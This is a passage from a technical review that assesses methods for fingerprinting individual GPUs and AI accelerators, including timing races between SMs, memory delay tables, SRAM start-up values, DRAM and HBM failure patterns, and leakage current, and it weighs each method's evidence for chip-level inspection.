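| Chip X, arrival | 235 | 222 | 228 | 220 |
| Chip X, number received | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
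| Chip Y, travel time | 205 | 207 | 209 | 210 |
| Chip Y, arrival | 235 | 217 | 229 | 220 |
| Chip Y, number received | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

SM 2 and SM 4 arrive almost together, so a difference of five ticks in one travel time reverses their order and makes the distance between the two readings 2. SM 1 arrives so late that it gets the same number on both chips and adds nothing to the distance. In the next round, new delays bring other pairs of SMs close together, and over many rounds the small differences add up.

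Tee and Happel ran the program 10 times with each of 2 seeds on each of 24 H200s, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they used 8 runs as the enrollment record and 2 as later readings, then repeated the analysis for the other ways of dividing the runs. They matched each later reading to the GPU with the closest enrolled reading for the same seed. This identified the correct GPU 98.8 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 97.3 to 99.5 percent. When they used two later readings and kept the better match, there were no errors, and the interval was 98.5 to 100 percent.

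The confidence intervals are narrower than the evidence supports, because they treat the runs as the sample when the runs came from only 24 chips, which form just 276 pairs. The intervals describe how reliably the program recognizes these particular GPUs. An inspector can't use them to estimate how likely a 25th H200 is to look like one of the 24, let alone what would happen among 100,000 chips. The section on how many chips a fingerprint can tell apart covers that larger case.

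The test was also easier than an inspection because every GPU in it was already on file. To reject a substitute chip that isn't on file, the inspector needs a threshold for how closely fingerprints must match, and Tee and Happel did not report how many false matches and false rejections any threshold would produce.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether fingerprints stay the same at other temperatures, after the GPU loses power, after it is transported, or as it ages. They also say the method needs trials on many more GPUs and seeds. The gap is serious because moving an accelerator involves both cutting its power and transporting it, and the browser studies found that even a reboot can change a reading.

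Laor and Oren (2025), in *LockedApart*, used a variant in which threads compete for a lock, a marker in shared memory that only one thread can hold at a time. A thread that gets the lock takes the next number, while the others move on and try again. On six PCs with GTX 1650 cards, the race was 16 times faster than the drawing method and 1.2 to 1.5 times as accurate, depending on the browser. On four Galaxy S23 phones, it was 310 times faster and 1.8 times as accurate. These results are preliminary, and Laor and Oren left the effect of time for later work. In the 2022 study, Laor and colleagues tried an earlier lock race on their ten i5-3470 PCs. It reached 98 percent accuracy in 150 milliseconds, while the drawing method reached 93 percent in about 8 seconds.

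### A stable map of memory delays

Races show that SMs differ in how long they take to reach a shared memory location. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured these times with a program that runs one SM while the others wait. The SM reads memory in a chain, where each read must finish before the next can begin, so the reads cannot overlap and obscure the delay. The program records the average time per read, then repeats the measurement for other memory locations and SMs to produce a table of delays with one row per SM.

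On an RTX 5090, a consumer card with 170 SMs, the table hardly changed during six hours at full load. The program took 358 snapshots, about one a minute, and each had a correlation of at least 0.9997 with the first. A typical read took roughly 350 clock cycles, and the median variation for one SM over time was 0.09 cycles. This is strong evidence that heavy work on the GPU does not necessarily spoil a timing fingerprint. However, the test was one uninterrupted run on one card at a median temperature of 62 °C, so it does not show whether the table would survive a reboot or a large change in temperature.

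The evidence that the table identifies a chip is much weaker. Alpay and Alpay report that a program assigned every row to the correct one of two chips, but the chips were different products: an RTX 5090 with 170 SMs and 31 GiB of usable memory, and an RTX PRO 6000 with 188 SMs and 95 GiB. An inspector could tell them apart by counting the SMs. The study covered five GPUs, each of a different model, so it could not compare two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and cite two earlier papers for same-model separation, but those papers are about side-channel attacks, in which one program spies on another through shared hardware.

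They attribute the pattern of delays to the network of wires and switches that connects the SMs to memory, where an SM's position determines how far its requests have to travel. The design sets these positions, so if this explanation is right, two perfect chips of the same model would have the same table. The table would then identify the model but not the individual chip, however stable it was.

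### What do the readings measure?

No study has established why one chip's readings differ from another's. Laor and colleagues showed their 2022 results to a committee of WebGL experts, who suggested that the chips might draw different amounts of power or respond differently to heat. Checking either idea requires design and manufacturing details that only the makers have. In the journal version, the team left the physical cause out of scope. Tee and Happel do not claim to know the cause either.

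Process variation is the likely cause, but it is not obvious how it would affect a program's readings. The units of a GPU work in step with a clock. On a healthy chip, an SM with slow transistors delivers its result on the same tick as one with fast transistors, because both finish in time. A program that counts ticks therefore cannot detect the differences of a few picoseconds described in the previous section unless something enlarges them. This could happen where signals pass between parts of the chip that have separate clocks. A signal that arrives just before a tick goes straight through, while one that arrives just after has to wait for the next tick, so a tiny difference in delay becomes a whole tick.

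A program might also tell chips apart by their power management. A chip lowers its clock speed when it gets too hot or draws too much power, and a chip that leaks more current reaches those limits sooner. In *CPU-Auth*, Swift (2024) tried to use this effect to identify ordinary processors. A web page makes the processor change speed by alternating between heavy work and rest, and repeatedly times a fixed calculation. A neural network then judges whether two such recordings come from the same device. Swift collected over 50,000 recordings, but only 225 devices supplied more than one. He reports up to 95 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

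That figure probably rests on only 40 comparisons. The reported accuracy, precision and recall of all three neural networks exactly match results possible in a test on 40 pairs, and the last batch contains 40 pairs when a program processes the 9,448 validation pairs in batches of 64. If so, 95 percent means 38 correct answers out of 40. Swift leaves comparing devices of the same model and testing the stability of the readings to future work.

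In *A Hardware Fingerprint Using GPU Core Frequency Variations* (2015), Li, Fu and Luo proposed adding a tiny timing circuit to each of the small arithmetic cores in an Nvidia chip to measure process variation directly. Sorting the cores by speed and taking 2 bits from each of 128 cores would give a 256-bit fingerprint. In preliminary experiments, the fastest core on a chip reached 2.2 times the frequency of the slowest. The added circuits make this a designed-in PUF rather than an intrinsic fingerprint, and Li, Fu and Luo did not test whether it identifies chips.

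### The pattern of disabled units

Chips of one model may also differ in a much cruder way. A large die often has defects, so manufacturers design it with more computing blocks than they intend to sell and switch some off permanently. The die in the H200 has 144 SMs, arranged in 72 pairs, and the customer gets 132. If the factory disables SMs in pairs, every H200 has 6 of its 72 pairs switched off. The number of ways to choose them is:

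72! / (6! × 66!) = 156,238,908

So there are at most about 156 million patterns of working SMs. On two chips with different patterns, the working SMs are in different positions, so their requests travel different distances to memory. The chips could therefore give different readings in a race or a table of delays even if every transistor on both were perfect.

The real number of patterns is probably smaller. Alpay and Alpay found that the working SMs of one H200 were split 66 and 66 between the two halves of its cache. If every H200 must have three pairs switched off on each side, there are 7,140 × 7,140, or about 51 million, possible patterns. If the factory instead never disabled more than one pair in any of the die's eight groups of nine, there would be about 15 million. The patterns are also unlikely to be equally common. When a die has fewer than six faulty pairs, the factory chooses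 which healthy ones to switch off, and a fixed rule for that choice would give many chips the same pattern.

Even so, disabled units alone could explain the H200 result. If only 10,000 patterns were in use, all equally common, the chance that any two of 24 chips shared one would be under 3 percent. A program that read only the pattern could therefore have recognized all 24 GPUs.

The pattern of disabled units cannot be the whole explanation for the GPUs in the 2022 lab tests. Intel's UHD 630 has all 24 of its execution units enabled, so it has no such pattern, yet the drawing method identified 15 of these machines with up to 55.5 percent accuracy, compared with 6.7 percent from guessing. The usual version of the GTX 1650 has 14 of its 16 SMs enabled. If the two disabled SMs are always a pair, only eight patterns are possible, so at least two of ten cards must share one. A program that used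 only the pattern could then be right at most 80 percent of the time on average, but the team reached 95.8 percent. Something else distinguished those machines, though the GTX 1650 test does not show whether it was in the cards or in the rest of the PCs.

If the fingerprint comes from which pairs are disabled, it would be very stable, because a disabled pair stays disabled at any temperature and after any number of reboots. Nvidia may also have the patterns in its production records, in which case it could supply enrollment data for chips it sold years ago. But a fixed number of patterns limits how many chips the fingerprint can tell apart, and a holder who works out a chip's pattern has something much simpler to imitate than billions of random transistor differences.

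### The server and its software

The remaining possible cause is software, which the reboot and browser tests have already shown to affect the drawing method. In *What Browsers Do in the Shaders*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found another timing signal that depends on what a computer has done before. A GPU program takes less time to prepare if the machine has already prepared a similar one, and a web page can detect the difference. Santos-Grueiro could not tell whether the browser, the driver or the operating system retained the earlier work, and attributed the signal only to the combination of the three.

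The same study collected 1,095 records of GPU behavior from volunteers' browsers, and no two were alike. Being unique isn't enough to make a record a fingerprint, because random noise would also produce 1,095 different records. A fingerprint must also stay the same between measurements, and exact matching was less reliable across repeat visits.

The host affects a race inside an H200 less than it affects a browser drawing, but it can still matter. The driver chooses the shared counter's physical address in the GPU's memory, and that address determines which part of the cache handles the counter and therefore how far each SM's requests travel. If the driver kept one address throughout a rental and picked another afterward, the program could be recognizing the rental session as well as the chip. Power limits, clock settings and driver versions may also differ between a cloud provider's servers.

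### An experiment to separate the causes

A few dozen plug-in H200 cards and several servers would be enough to settle much of this. The researchers would need control of the machines, which cloud customers normally don't have, and some help from Nvidia.

Researchers would first read each card many times, with reboots, full power cuts and driver reinstallations in between, to measure how much readings from the same card vary (the within-chip distance). They would then move the cards at random between servers and slots and read them again, as Laor and colleagues did with two processors. This would show whether the fingerprint comes from the card and moves with it, or comes from the host and stays with the server.

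Separating the effects of process variation from those of disabled units takes more care. The simplest test would compare two chips with the same pattern of disabled units, but if all 156 million patterns were equally common, the researchers would need about 15,000 chips for an even chance of finding a matching pair. They could instead restrict the race to positions that work on both chips. Each H200 lacks 12 of its 144 SMs, so any two have at least 120 working positions in common. The researchers would need a map from Nvidia showing where each numbered SM sits on the die, since the numbering may skip the disabled ones.

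If the two chips became indistinguishable when only the shared positions took part, the original fingerprint mostly reflected which units were disabled on each chip. If the program could still tell them apart after reboots and in either server, the difference would have to come from the silicon, most likely from process variation. Repeating the race at several temperatures and clock speeds would help to confirm this, because heating a chip changes its transistor delays but not the positions of its units.

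## Do memory cells reveal which chip they belong to?

Memory cells can identify small chips, and researchers understand the physical cause far better than they do for races between SMs. When a processor powers on, each cell of its fast memory settles at 0 or 1 before any program has written to it, and most cells settle the same way every time. Researchers have used the resulting pattern to recognize individual microcontrollers and, in a 2015 study, Nvidia graphics cards. Data-center accelerators have the same kind of memory on the processor die, but modern processors tend to clear it before an outsider's program can read it.

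### Why a cell starts as 0 or 1

Engineers build registers and caches from static random-access memory (SRAM), a fast type of memory. The core of each SRAM cell is a loop of two inverters, each feeding its output to the other. If the left inverter outputs 1, the right one outputs 0, which keeps the left output at 1. The opposite state is equally stable. Unlike a ring oscillator, the loop settles into one state and holds it.

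While the chip is off, both of the cell's outputs are at 0 volts and it stores nothing. As the supply voltage rises, both outputs rise too, and each starts to switch on the transistor that pulls the other down. This balance is unstable, so one output drops to 0, which drives the other to 1.

The threshold voltages of the four transistors in the loop largely determine which output drops. *Estimation during Design Phases of Suitable SRAM Cells for PUF Applications* (2024) uses these voltages to predict a cell's start-up value. If the left inverter has the higher thresholds, the right inverter conducts sooner and pulls its output to 0. The left inverter then holds that 0. In the paper's layout, the stored bit is the right output, so the cell starts as 0.

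A shift that affects the whole die raises or lowers both inverters' thresholds together, so it has little effect on the cell's start-up value (*Silicon Dating*, 2020). That value therefore depends mostly on the random mismatch between neighboring transistors.

If the mismatch in a cell is small, electrical noise can decide the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the mismatch across many cells has a standard deviation of 22 millivolts, as in the earlier Pelgrom example, and that the noise at each power-up has a standard deviation of 2.5 millivolts. Two power-ups of the same chip would then disagree in about 5 percent of the cells, almost all of them nearly balanced. Consistent with this, *SRAM-Based PUF Reliability Prediction Using Cell-Imbalance Characterization in the State Space Diagram* (2022) found that most cells in a memory switched off and on 1,000 times had a preferred value,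 and only a few had none. Temperature and years of use can also change a cell's value, as a later section describes.

### Counting the bits that differ

Researchers usually compare two start-up patterns by their fractional Hamming distance, the share of positions at which the bits differ:

fractional Hamming distance = number of differing bits / number of bits compared

Two unrelated random patterns differ at about half of their positions, so the ideal distance between chips is 50 percent. In *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015) tested Nvidia graphics processors and found distances of about 5 percent within a chip and 40 to 60 percent between chips. The example below uses invented bits, but its distances are typical of those processors.

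| Reading | Start-up values of 20 cells | Bits that differ from the record | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A, enrollment record | 10110 01001 11010 01010 | | |
| Chip A, powered up again | 10110 01101 11010 01010 | 1 | 5% |
| Chip B, same model | 00111 11000 10011 11100 | 9 | 45% |

A threshold of 25 percent separates the two chips. With only 20 bits, though, about 2 percent of unrelated chips would fall under it by chance. With 1,000 independent bits this would practically never happen, and even a small memory has many thousands of cells.

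Microcontrollers give similar distances. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested 28 STM32 boards, 14 each of two models made in a 90-nanometer process. They enrolled each board by recording each cell's more frequent value across 50 power-ups. At 25 °C, new readings differed from this record by 3.87 percent on average for one model and 4.24 percent for the other. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI*, a survey of published designs by Li and Merchant (2026), lists average between-chip distances of roughly 43 to 51 percent for SRAM start-up values.

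The memory must lose power before each reading. Zeinzinger and colleagues cut their boards' USB power because an ordinary reset on these microcontrollers keeps the SRAM powered, so it retains its old contents. An inspector would likewise have to shut an accelerator down completely, then read the memory before anything else wrote to it.

### What the tests on PCs and graphics cards found

The European project PUFFIN, a collaboration between three universities and the security company Intrinsic ID, tried to find such fingerprints in standard PC parts. The project announced that its software could detect fine differences between apparently identical graphics processors (Owano, 2012, *PUFFIN offers graphics card breakthrough versus break-in*). The researchers hoped to use those differences to log people in to online accounts.

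The project's leader, Tanja Lange, told Threatpost in *Authentication Implications in Uniquely Identifiable Graphics Cards* that software might imitate a GPU's behavior, and that the team could not yet guarantee a real GPU was answering. An inspector would have the same problem, because a start-up pattern is a single fixed response that could be recorded and replayed.

PUFFIN also helped fund the 2015 study by Van Aubel and colleagues, which contains the project's detailed evidence on graphics cards, along with a long search for start-up values in ordinary PC processors. They looked at AMD64 processors, the family used in most PCs and servers. They chose the XMM registers, which hold data for vector instructions, because start-up code had little reason to touch them. They read the registers at three successively earlier points:

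1. At the start of the operating system, the registers of one processor core were all zeros. Those of the other held leftovers, including pieces of text from the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system.
2. At the start of the bootloader, every register they read was zero except one. It held a fill pattern that the computer's firmware had used to set up main memory.
3. Inside the firmware itself, all the registers were zero. The researchers had replaced the manufacturer's firmware with an open-source version, coreboot, so that their code could run this early.

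The last result agrees with AMD's manual, which states that the processor clears these registers at power-up. The team then tested the cache, part of which the firmware fills with zeros and uses as working memory before main memory is ready. They removed the instructions that write the zeros, but the cache still held mostly zeros, and the rest was predictable data from the program itself. Van Aubel and colleagues concluded that the processor wipes its cache before the first read. They completed the series on only one model, the AMD E-350.

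The graphics cards' memory was more accessible. The Nvidia GTX 295, a consumer card released in 2009, has two GPUs, each with 30 multiprocessors, the forerunners of today's SMs. Each multiprocessor has 16 kilobytes of SRAM that programs can use directly. The researchers used a short program in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs, to copy out this memory without first writing to it. They read 490,800 of the 491,520 bytes on each of 17 GPUs, or almost 4 million bits per chip.

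Each GPU produced similar patterns at every power-up, and the patterns differed greatly between GPUs. The distances between chips, 40 to 60 percent, cover all the devices, but the researchers plotted the distance within a chip, about 5 percent, for only one GPU. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a much noisier chip would still be easy to recognize. The SRAM is part of the GPU die, so a match would identify the processor itself.

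Van Aubel and colleagues found that a newer version of Nvidia's driver spoiled the method, apparently by clearing large parts of the SRAM before their program could read them. The program also retrieved no start-up data from a newer Nvidia card or from cards made by ATI, then Nvidia's main rival. The researchers suspected that manufacturers were deliberately suppressing the effect, because leftover memory contents can expose one user's data to another.

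### Provoking errors while the chip runs

Some methods avoid the clearing problem by pushing a running chip until it makes mistakes and using the pattern of mistakes as the fingerprint. *G-PUF* (Forlin, Husemann and colleagues, 2020) does this on GPUs with a program written entirely in CUDA. According to Li and Merchant, the program multiplies matrices while the GPU runs above its normal clock speed. Some signals then arrive too late, producing wrong bits in the results. The fingerprint therefore comes from signal-path delays, as in the clock sweeps described earlier, and does not depend on what the memory held at power-up.

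Forlin and colleagues report a reliability of 90.09 percent, so about 10 percent of the bits changed between readings of the same GPU. That is about twice the rate for the GTX 295's SRAM, though error correction or a generous threshold could tolerate it. They also report a uniformity of 55.61 percent and call both results comparable to those of memory-based PUFs.

Uniformity is the share of 1s in a response, ideally 50 percent, and it does not measure how much two chips differ. If every GPU gave the same response, uniformity could still be 55.61 percent while the between-chip distance was zero. Li and Merchant list 55.61 percent as the between-chip distance, which conflicts with the original abstract. Neither the abstract nor the survey gives the number of GPUs tested. G-PUF is therefore weak evidence that anyone can tell two GPUs of the same model apart by their errors, and none of that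 evidence comes from a data-center accelerator. To use G-PUF on one, an inspector would need clock speeds beyond the range that the manufacturer supports.

In 2015 Bacha and Teodorescu, in *Authenticache*, found a way to read mismatch in SRAM without a power-up. They lowered the cache's supply voltage until its weakest cells began to fail. The processor's error-correction circuit repaired the faults and logged their locations, so the computer kept working while the researchers mapped the weak cells. In a 4-megabyte cache, 122 lines (small blocks of data) had produced errors by the time the voltage was 65 millivolts below the level of the first error.

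A tester can also use the map to challenge the chip by naming two lines. The response is 0 or 1 depending on which line is closer to one with an error. A cache with 10,000 lines contains about 50 million pairs. On real hardware, 64-bit responses from different caches differed in about 44 percent of their bits, while responses from the same cache differed in less than 6 percent, even after 25 °C of warming. But the eight caches all belonged to one Intel Itanium processor, and Bacha and Teodorescu tested larger numbers only in simulation. Nvidia's data-center GPUs have error correction too, but an inspector would need permission to lower the voltage and access to a log showing where each error occurred.

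### Main memory and stacked memory

An accelerator's main memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory must refresh every cell many times a second. Cells differ in how fast they leak and how strongly they respond to a read. Researchers have used several kinds of failure as fingerprints. The times below are Li and Merchant's figures for a single reading.

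| What the tester does | Why cells respond differently | Time per reading |
|---|---|---|
| Powers up the memory and reads it before writing | On some chips, cells have preferred start-up values | Minutes |
| Slows or stops the refresh | Some cells lose their charge sooner | About 1 to 6 minutes |
| Reads the same rows over and over (Rowhammer) | The disturbance drains some neighboring cells faster | About 1 to 2 minutes |
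| Reads faster than the specification allows | Some cells need longer to deliver a readable signal | About 3 to 90 milliseconds |

Most cells do not fail in these tests, so the fractional Hamming distance can mislead. Suppose two chips each have 10 failing cells among 1,000, with none in common. Their readings differ in only 20 cells, a distance of 2 percent, which looks like a match. Researchers therefore often use the Jaccard index, the number of cells that fail in both readings divided by the number that fail in at least one. It is 0 percent for these two chips and would be 100 percent for identical readings.

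*Memory-Centric Computing* (2026) describes one of the larger tests of fingerprinting chips by reading them too fast. It covered 223 chips of LPDDR4, a type of memory common in phones, from all three major manufacturers. A fingerprint took 88.2 milliseconds. According to Li and Merchant, the Jaccard index, a measure of overlap, was at least 65 percent for readings of the same chip and at most 25 percent for different chips.

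Rowhammer has the strongest results on ordinary computers. *FP-Rowhammer* (Venugopalan, Lowe-Power and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that needs no administrator rights and takes less than five seconds. It hammers the same blocks of memory several times, because a given cell does not flip on every attempt, and then compares how often each bit flipped. On 98 DDR4 memory modules, the plug-in cards used in PCs and servers, it reached 99.91 percent accuracy, with no decline over ten days. The accuracy figure includes the many easy comparisons between different modules. The program made no false matches but missed about 3 percent of the true ones.

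*In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation* (Başer, Yüksel and colleagues, June 2026) reported a new kind of DRAM fingerprint. The researchers filled half of a group of rows with 1s and the other half with 0s, then sent commands so quickly that 2 to 32 rows connected to the same wires at once. The opposing charges nearly canceled, so small differences in the circuit tipped each wire toward 0 or 1, as in an SRAM cell at power-up. The average Jaccard index, a measure of similarity, was 89 to 95 percent within a device and 2 to 4 percent between devices.

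All 112 chips in that analysis came from SK hynix, because the technique did not work on the Samsung and Micron chips that the team tried. The researchers also picked the most repeatable group of rows in each region, which favors the method. They sent commands from a programmable chip that replaced the normal memory controller. On an accelerator, the controller is inside the GPU, and an outsider cannot replace it.

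Data-center accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies. HBM varies in ways that could provide a fingerprint. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021) found that channels, the separately accessible sections of a stack, fail differently at low voltage because of process variation, and that most faults cluster in small regions. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) measured failures in four HBM2 chips, including failures after cells went 1, 2 or 4 seconds without refresh. Neither study tested whether the failures identify a stack. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have used HBM as a fingerprint.

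Error correction makes it harder to identify newer accelerators by their memory cells. HBM3, the memory on the H100, corrects many errors inside the stack before the data leave it, as *RangeGuard* (2026) explains, so an inspector cannot see isolated weak cells. The same paper cites a 54-day Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times, or about once per 34 years of running a single GPU. Natural errors are therefore too rare for an inspector to rely on, and provoking them would require control of the refresh, timing or voltage settings.

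Even a perfect HBM fingerprint would identify the memory, not the processor. NVIDIA describes the H100 as a GPU chip and 80 gigabytes of HBM3 on a single package, and the memory stacks are separate dies connected to the GPU through a layer of silicon wiring. Plug-in modules like those in the Rowhammer test can be moved to another computer in a minute, and the fingerprint moves with them. Moving HBM stacks to another GPU without breaking them would be much harder, so a match would be useful indirect evidence about the package, assuming nobody had rebuilt it.

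### Can anyone read start-up values on a current accelerator?

SRAM on the GPU die would be the better target, but three obstacles stand between an inspector and its start-up values.

An outsider's code cannot run early enough to save the SRAM contents. Van Aubel and colleagues could at least install their own firmware on the AMD computer, but a security processor on the H100 checks Nvidia's digital signature on the main control firmware before starting it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). An inspector therefore cannot substitute a version that saves the contents first. Much of the firmware is also secret, and Gu and colleagues had to infer what the security processors do from their traffic with the driver and from Nvidia's patents.

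Clearing memory is also part of the security that customers pay for. Data have to be unencrypted inside the GPU while it works on them, so anything left in memory could leak to the next user. Gu and colleagues include memory scrubbing, which overwrites old contents, among the operations that Nvidia's confidential-computing system has to handle. Nvidia would be reluctant to let any program read uncleared memory.

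Error correction is a purely technical reason to clear the memory. A common scheme stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. Just after power-up, the check bits are as random as the data and rarely match it. Of the 256 possible outcomes of the check, 1 indicates no error and 72 indicate a single wrong bit that the circuit can repair. The other 183 indicate an uncorrectable error, so about 71 percent of words would raise an error on the first read. The chip or its firmware therefore has to write valid values into such memory before programs use it, which erases the start-up pattern.

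Only the manufacturer could get around these obstacles. If Nvidia's firmware clears the memory, the company could sign a version that reads a few kilobytes of SRAM first, and install it on accelerators already in use. If the circuitry clears the memory at power-up, as it does with the registers of AMD's processors, updated firmware would run too late to read the pattern. It is unclear from Nvidia's public documentation which is the case for the H100 or its successors. For future chips, Van Aubel and colleagues suggest special instructions that use the pattern inside the processor without releasing it, which would also make it harder for the holder to copy. In either case, the inspector would have to trust Nvidia's firmware or circuitry to report the true pattern.

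## Can leakage current and power draw identify a chip?

Leakage current is more sensitive to process variation than path delay is, but it is harder to use to identify a chip. An inspector usually gets one reading for the whole chip, and a temperature change of a few degrees can shift that reading as much as the difference between two chips. Tests on thousands of data-center GPUs show lasting differences in speed and power between GPUs of the same model. Those differences are enough to sort chips into rough groups, but no published study appears to have used them to identify an individual accelerator.

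### How leakage depends on threshold voltage and temperature

A switched-off transistor leaks because a few electrons have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier in the channel. Engineers call this subthreshold leakage. When the gate is at 0 volts, the standard formula is:

I = I0 × e^(−Vth / (n × kT/q))

Vth is the threshold voltage, and I0 depends mainly on the transistor's dimensions and materials. The slope factor n describes how well the gate controls the channel. It is 1 for an ideal transistor and somewhat higher for a real one. The term kT/q is the thermal voltage, where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and q is the charge of an electron.

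Suppose two chips have threshold voltages of 0.30 and 0.29 volts, a slope factor of 1.3 and a temperature of 350 kelvins (77 °C). The thermal voltage is then 30.2 millivolts, and multiplying it by the slope factor gives 39.2 millivolts. The second chip's threshold is 10 millivolts lower, so it leaks e^(10/39.2), or 1.29, times as much current as the first.

Heat raises the thermal voltage and lowers the threshold, here by an assumed 1 millivolt per kelvin. With I0 held constant, the first chip's leakage rises by 26 percent when it warms by 5 kelvins and by 29 percent when it warms by 5.5 kelvins. An inspector who misjudges the temperature by about 5 kelvins therefore can't tell the two chips apart.

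Even with good cooling, temperature varies enough to change leakage. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) measured a median GPU temperature of 53 °C in a water-cooled cluster of 384 H100s, with a spread of 2 degrees either way. By the formula, leakage differs by more than 20 percent between 51 and 55 °C.

### From one total to many readings

A chip's total leakage is the sum of the leakage from billions of transistors, and the random differences between them almost cancel. In the earlier Pelgrom example, individual thresholds scatter by about 16 millivolts around the die's average, so one transistor's leakage typically differs from the average by about 40 percent. Over a billion transistors, the relative scatter of the total falls to about 0.001 percent, so the inspector sees only the shift that affects the whole die.

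Suppose that this shift makes leakage vary among chips by 20 percent (one standard deviation), and that the inspector can repeat a reading to within 2 percent. The ratio of these two figures is 10, so a reading provides about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of identifying information. With a threshold that wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine chips, about 15 percent of randomly chosen substitutes would pass. An operator with 20 spare chips would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that passes.

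More readings help if each one gives the transistors different weights. A gate's leakage depends on its inputs, so a tester who loads new inputs changes each gate's share of the total. Suppose two gates are designed to leak 10 and 30 units in one input state, and 40 and 20 units in another. On a real chip, the tester measures totals of 39 and 66 instead of the expected 40 and 60. The chip looks average from the first total alone, but from both totals the tester can calculate that the first gate leaks 20 percent more than designed and the second 10 percent less.

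In *Quantitative Intellectual Property Protection Using Physical-Level Characterization*, Wei, Nahapetian and Potkonjak (2013) applied this idea to whole circuits. Their method, gate-level characterization, calculates each gate's threshold voltage and channel length from leakage and switching power in many input states. They tested it only in simulation, on standard circuits of up to 19,253 gates, and the error in threshold voltage stayed below 1.3 percent. They calculated that even among millions of chips, two would almost never share an identity.

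The method is hard to apply to a chip as large as an accelerator because it needs about as many measurements as there are gates to solve for. Wei and colleagues call this infeasible for a design with millions of gates. They suggest changing the inputs of only a small segment, but the rest of the chip keeps leaking. If a billion gates leaked 100 watts in total, a segment of 1,000 gates would contribute 0.0001 watts. Warming the chip by 0.00002 kelvins would change the total by the same amount. Wei and colleagues consider path delay easier to measure because each path can contain fewer than 10 gates.

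Their equations also treat each gate's leakage as independent of its neighbors, which may be inaccurate. *Modeling and Analysis of Loading Effect in Leakage of Nano-Scaled Bulk-CMOS Logic* (2007) explains that current leaking into a wire shifts the wire's voltage slightly, which changes the leakage of the gates connected to it. In 10,000 simulations with random process variation, this effect nearly doubled the highest leakage.

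Measuring the current at separate supply connections divides the total more directly, and researchers have tried it on real chips. Power enters a chip at many points, and each point mostly feeds the circuits near it. Test engineers measure the current while nothing on the chip is switching, because a defect can increase it. As normal leakage grew, a single limit for the whole chip stopped separating good chips from defective ones, so Plusquellic, Acharyya and colleagues (2006), in *Quiescent-Signal Analysis*, measured at several supply points to reduce the normal leakage in each reading.

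*Leveraging the Power Grid for Localizing Trojans and Defects* (Plusquellic, 2010) used such readings from 12 chips made in a 65-nanometer process to locate anomalies within a chip. *GDS-II Trojan detection using multiple supply pad VDD and GND IDDQs* (Wilcox, Saqib and Plusquellic, 2015) averaged over chips to remove the variation within each die. As in the timing studies of Trojans, this variation is what an inspector would want to keep to identify a chip.

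*SALSy* (2023) describes a 65-nanometer test chip with eight blocks, each with its own switchable power supply. The team measured 20 packaged chips. They turned on one block at a time, with no clock or data, and got a series of leakage values for each chip. The aim was to compare protected and unprotected versions of the same circuits, not to tell chips apart.

An outsider cannot easily repeat this on a finished accelerator, because its many supply connections join shared copper layers in the package and circuit board. According to UNM, supply-current measurements give a coarser, regional view of a chip than path delays do. Electromagnetic emissions from the same currents may give a more local view.

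### Differences among GPUs of the same model

Ordinary benchmarks detect some of the die-wide variation without special access. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022) ran a matrix multiplication on more than 90 percent of the GPUs in five large clusters. Within a cluster, where all GPUs were the same model, speed varied by 8 percent on average.

Two of the V100s, which are older Nvidia data-center GPUs, both ran at about 44 °C and drew nearly the same power, close to their 300-watt limit. One ran at a median of 1,327 megahertz and the other at 1,440, and their running times differed by 8 percent. The slower chip probably leaks more current, which uses up more of the 300 watts and forces a lower clock speed. Sinha and colleagues did not isolate leakage as the cause, but Ujeniya and colleagues also attribute such gaps to variation in leakage and achievable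 clock speed.

When a workload stays below the power limit, chips differ in power draw rather than clock speed. V100s training an image-recognition model one GPU at a time all ran at top clock speed, but their power draw differed by 24 percent. Programs limited by memory show much less variation. In the tests by Ujeniya and colleagues, the speed of a memory-heavy program varied by less than 0.05 percent across several GPU models, including the H100 and H200.

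More recent studies cover newer chips. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in production data centers. *GEM* (Wawdhane, Kumar and Das, 2026) ran a language model on 128 L40s. Ujeniya and colleagues tested A100s and H100s repeatedly over several months.

| Study | GPUs | Difference between GPUs | Difference between runs on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
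| Sinha and colleagues | V100, cluster of 27,648 | 8% | 0.12% (median) |
| Sinha and colleagues | V100, cluster of 416 | 9% | 0.44% (median) |
| Sinha and colleagues | AMD MI60, cluster of 328 | 7% | 6.06% (median) |
| Golden and colleagues | V100, A100, H100 and H200, more than 20,000 in all | 1.64% to 14.04% | 0.98% to 6.46% |
| Wawdhane and colleagues | L40, 128 | 27.7% | not given |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | A100 (304) and H100 (384) | up to 5% | under 1% |

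The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Sinha and colleagues left out outliers, while Wawdhane and colleagues compared the fastest GPU with the slowest.

The differences between GPUs tend to last. In one server with eight L40s, a gap of up to 7.7 percent persisted for a week. In the 2022 study, eight of the ten slowest GPUs in the matrix test were also outliers when training the image model. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes a GPU's performance variability as consistent over time and growing as transistors shrink. But according to *PACER* (2026), language models cause significant variation over time on a single GPU, because they consist of short computations with changing demands. An inspector would get more consistent measurements from a long, steady calculation.

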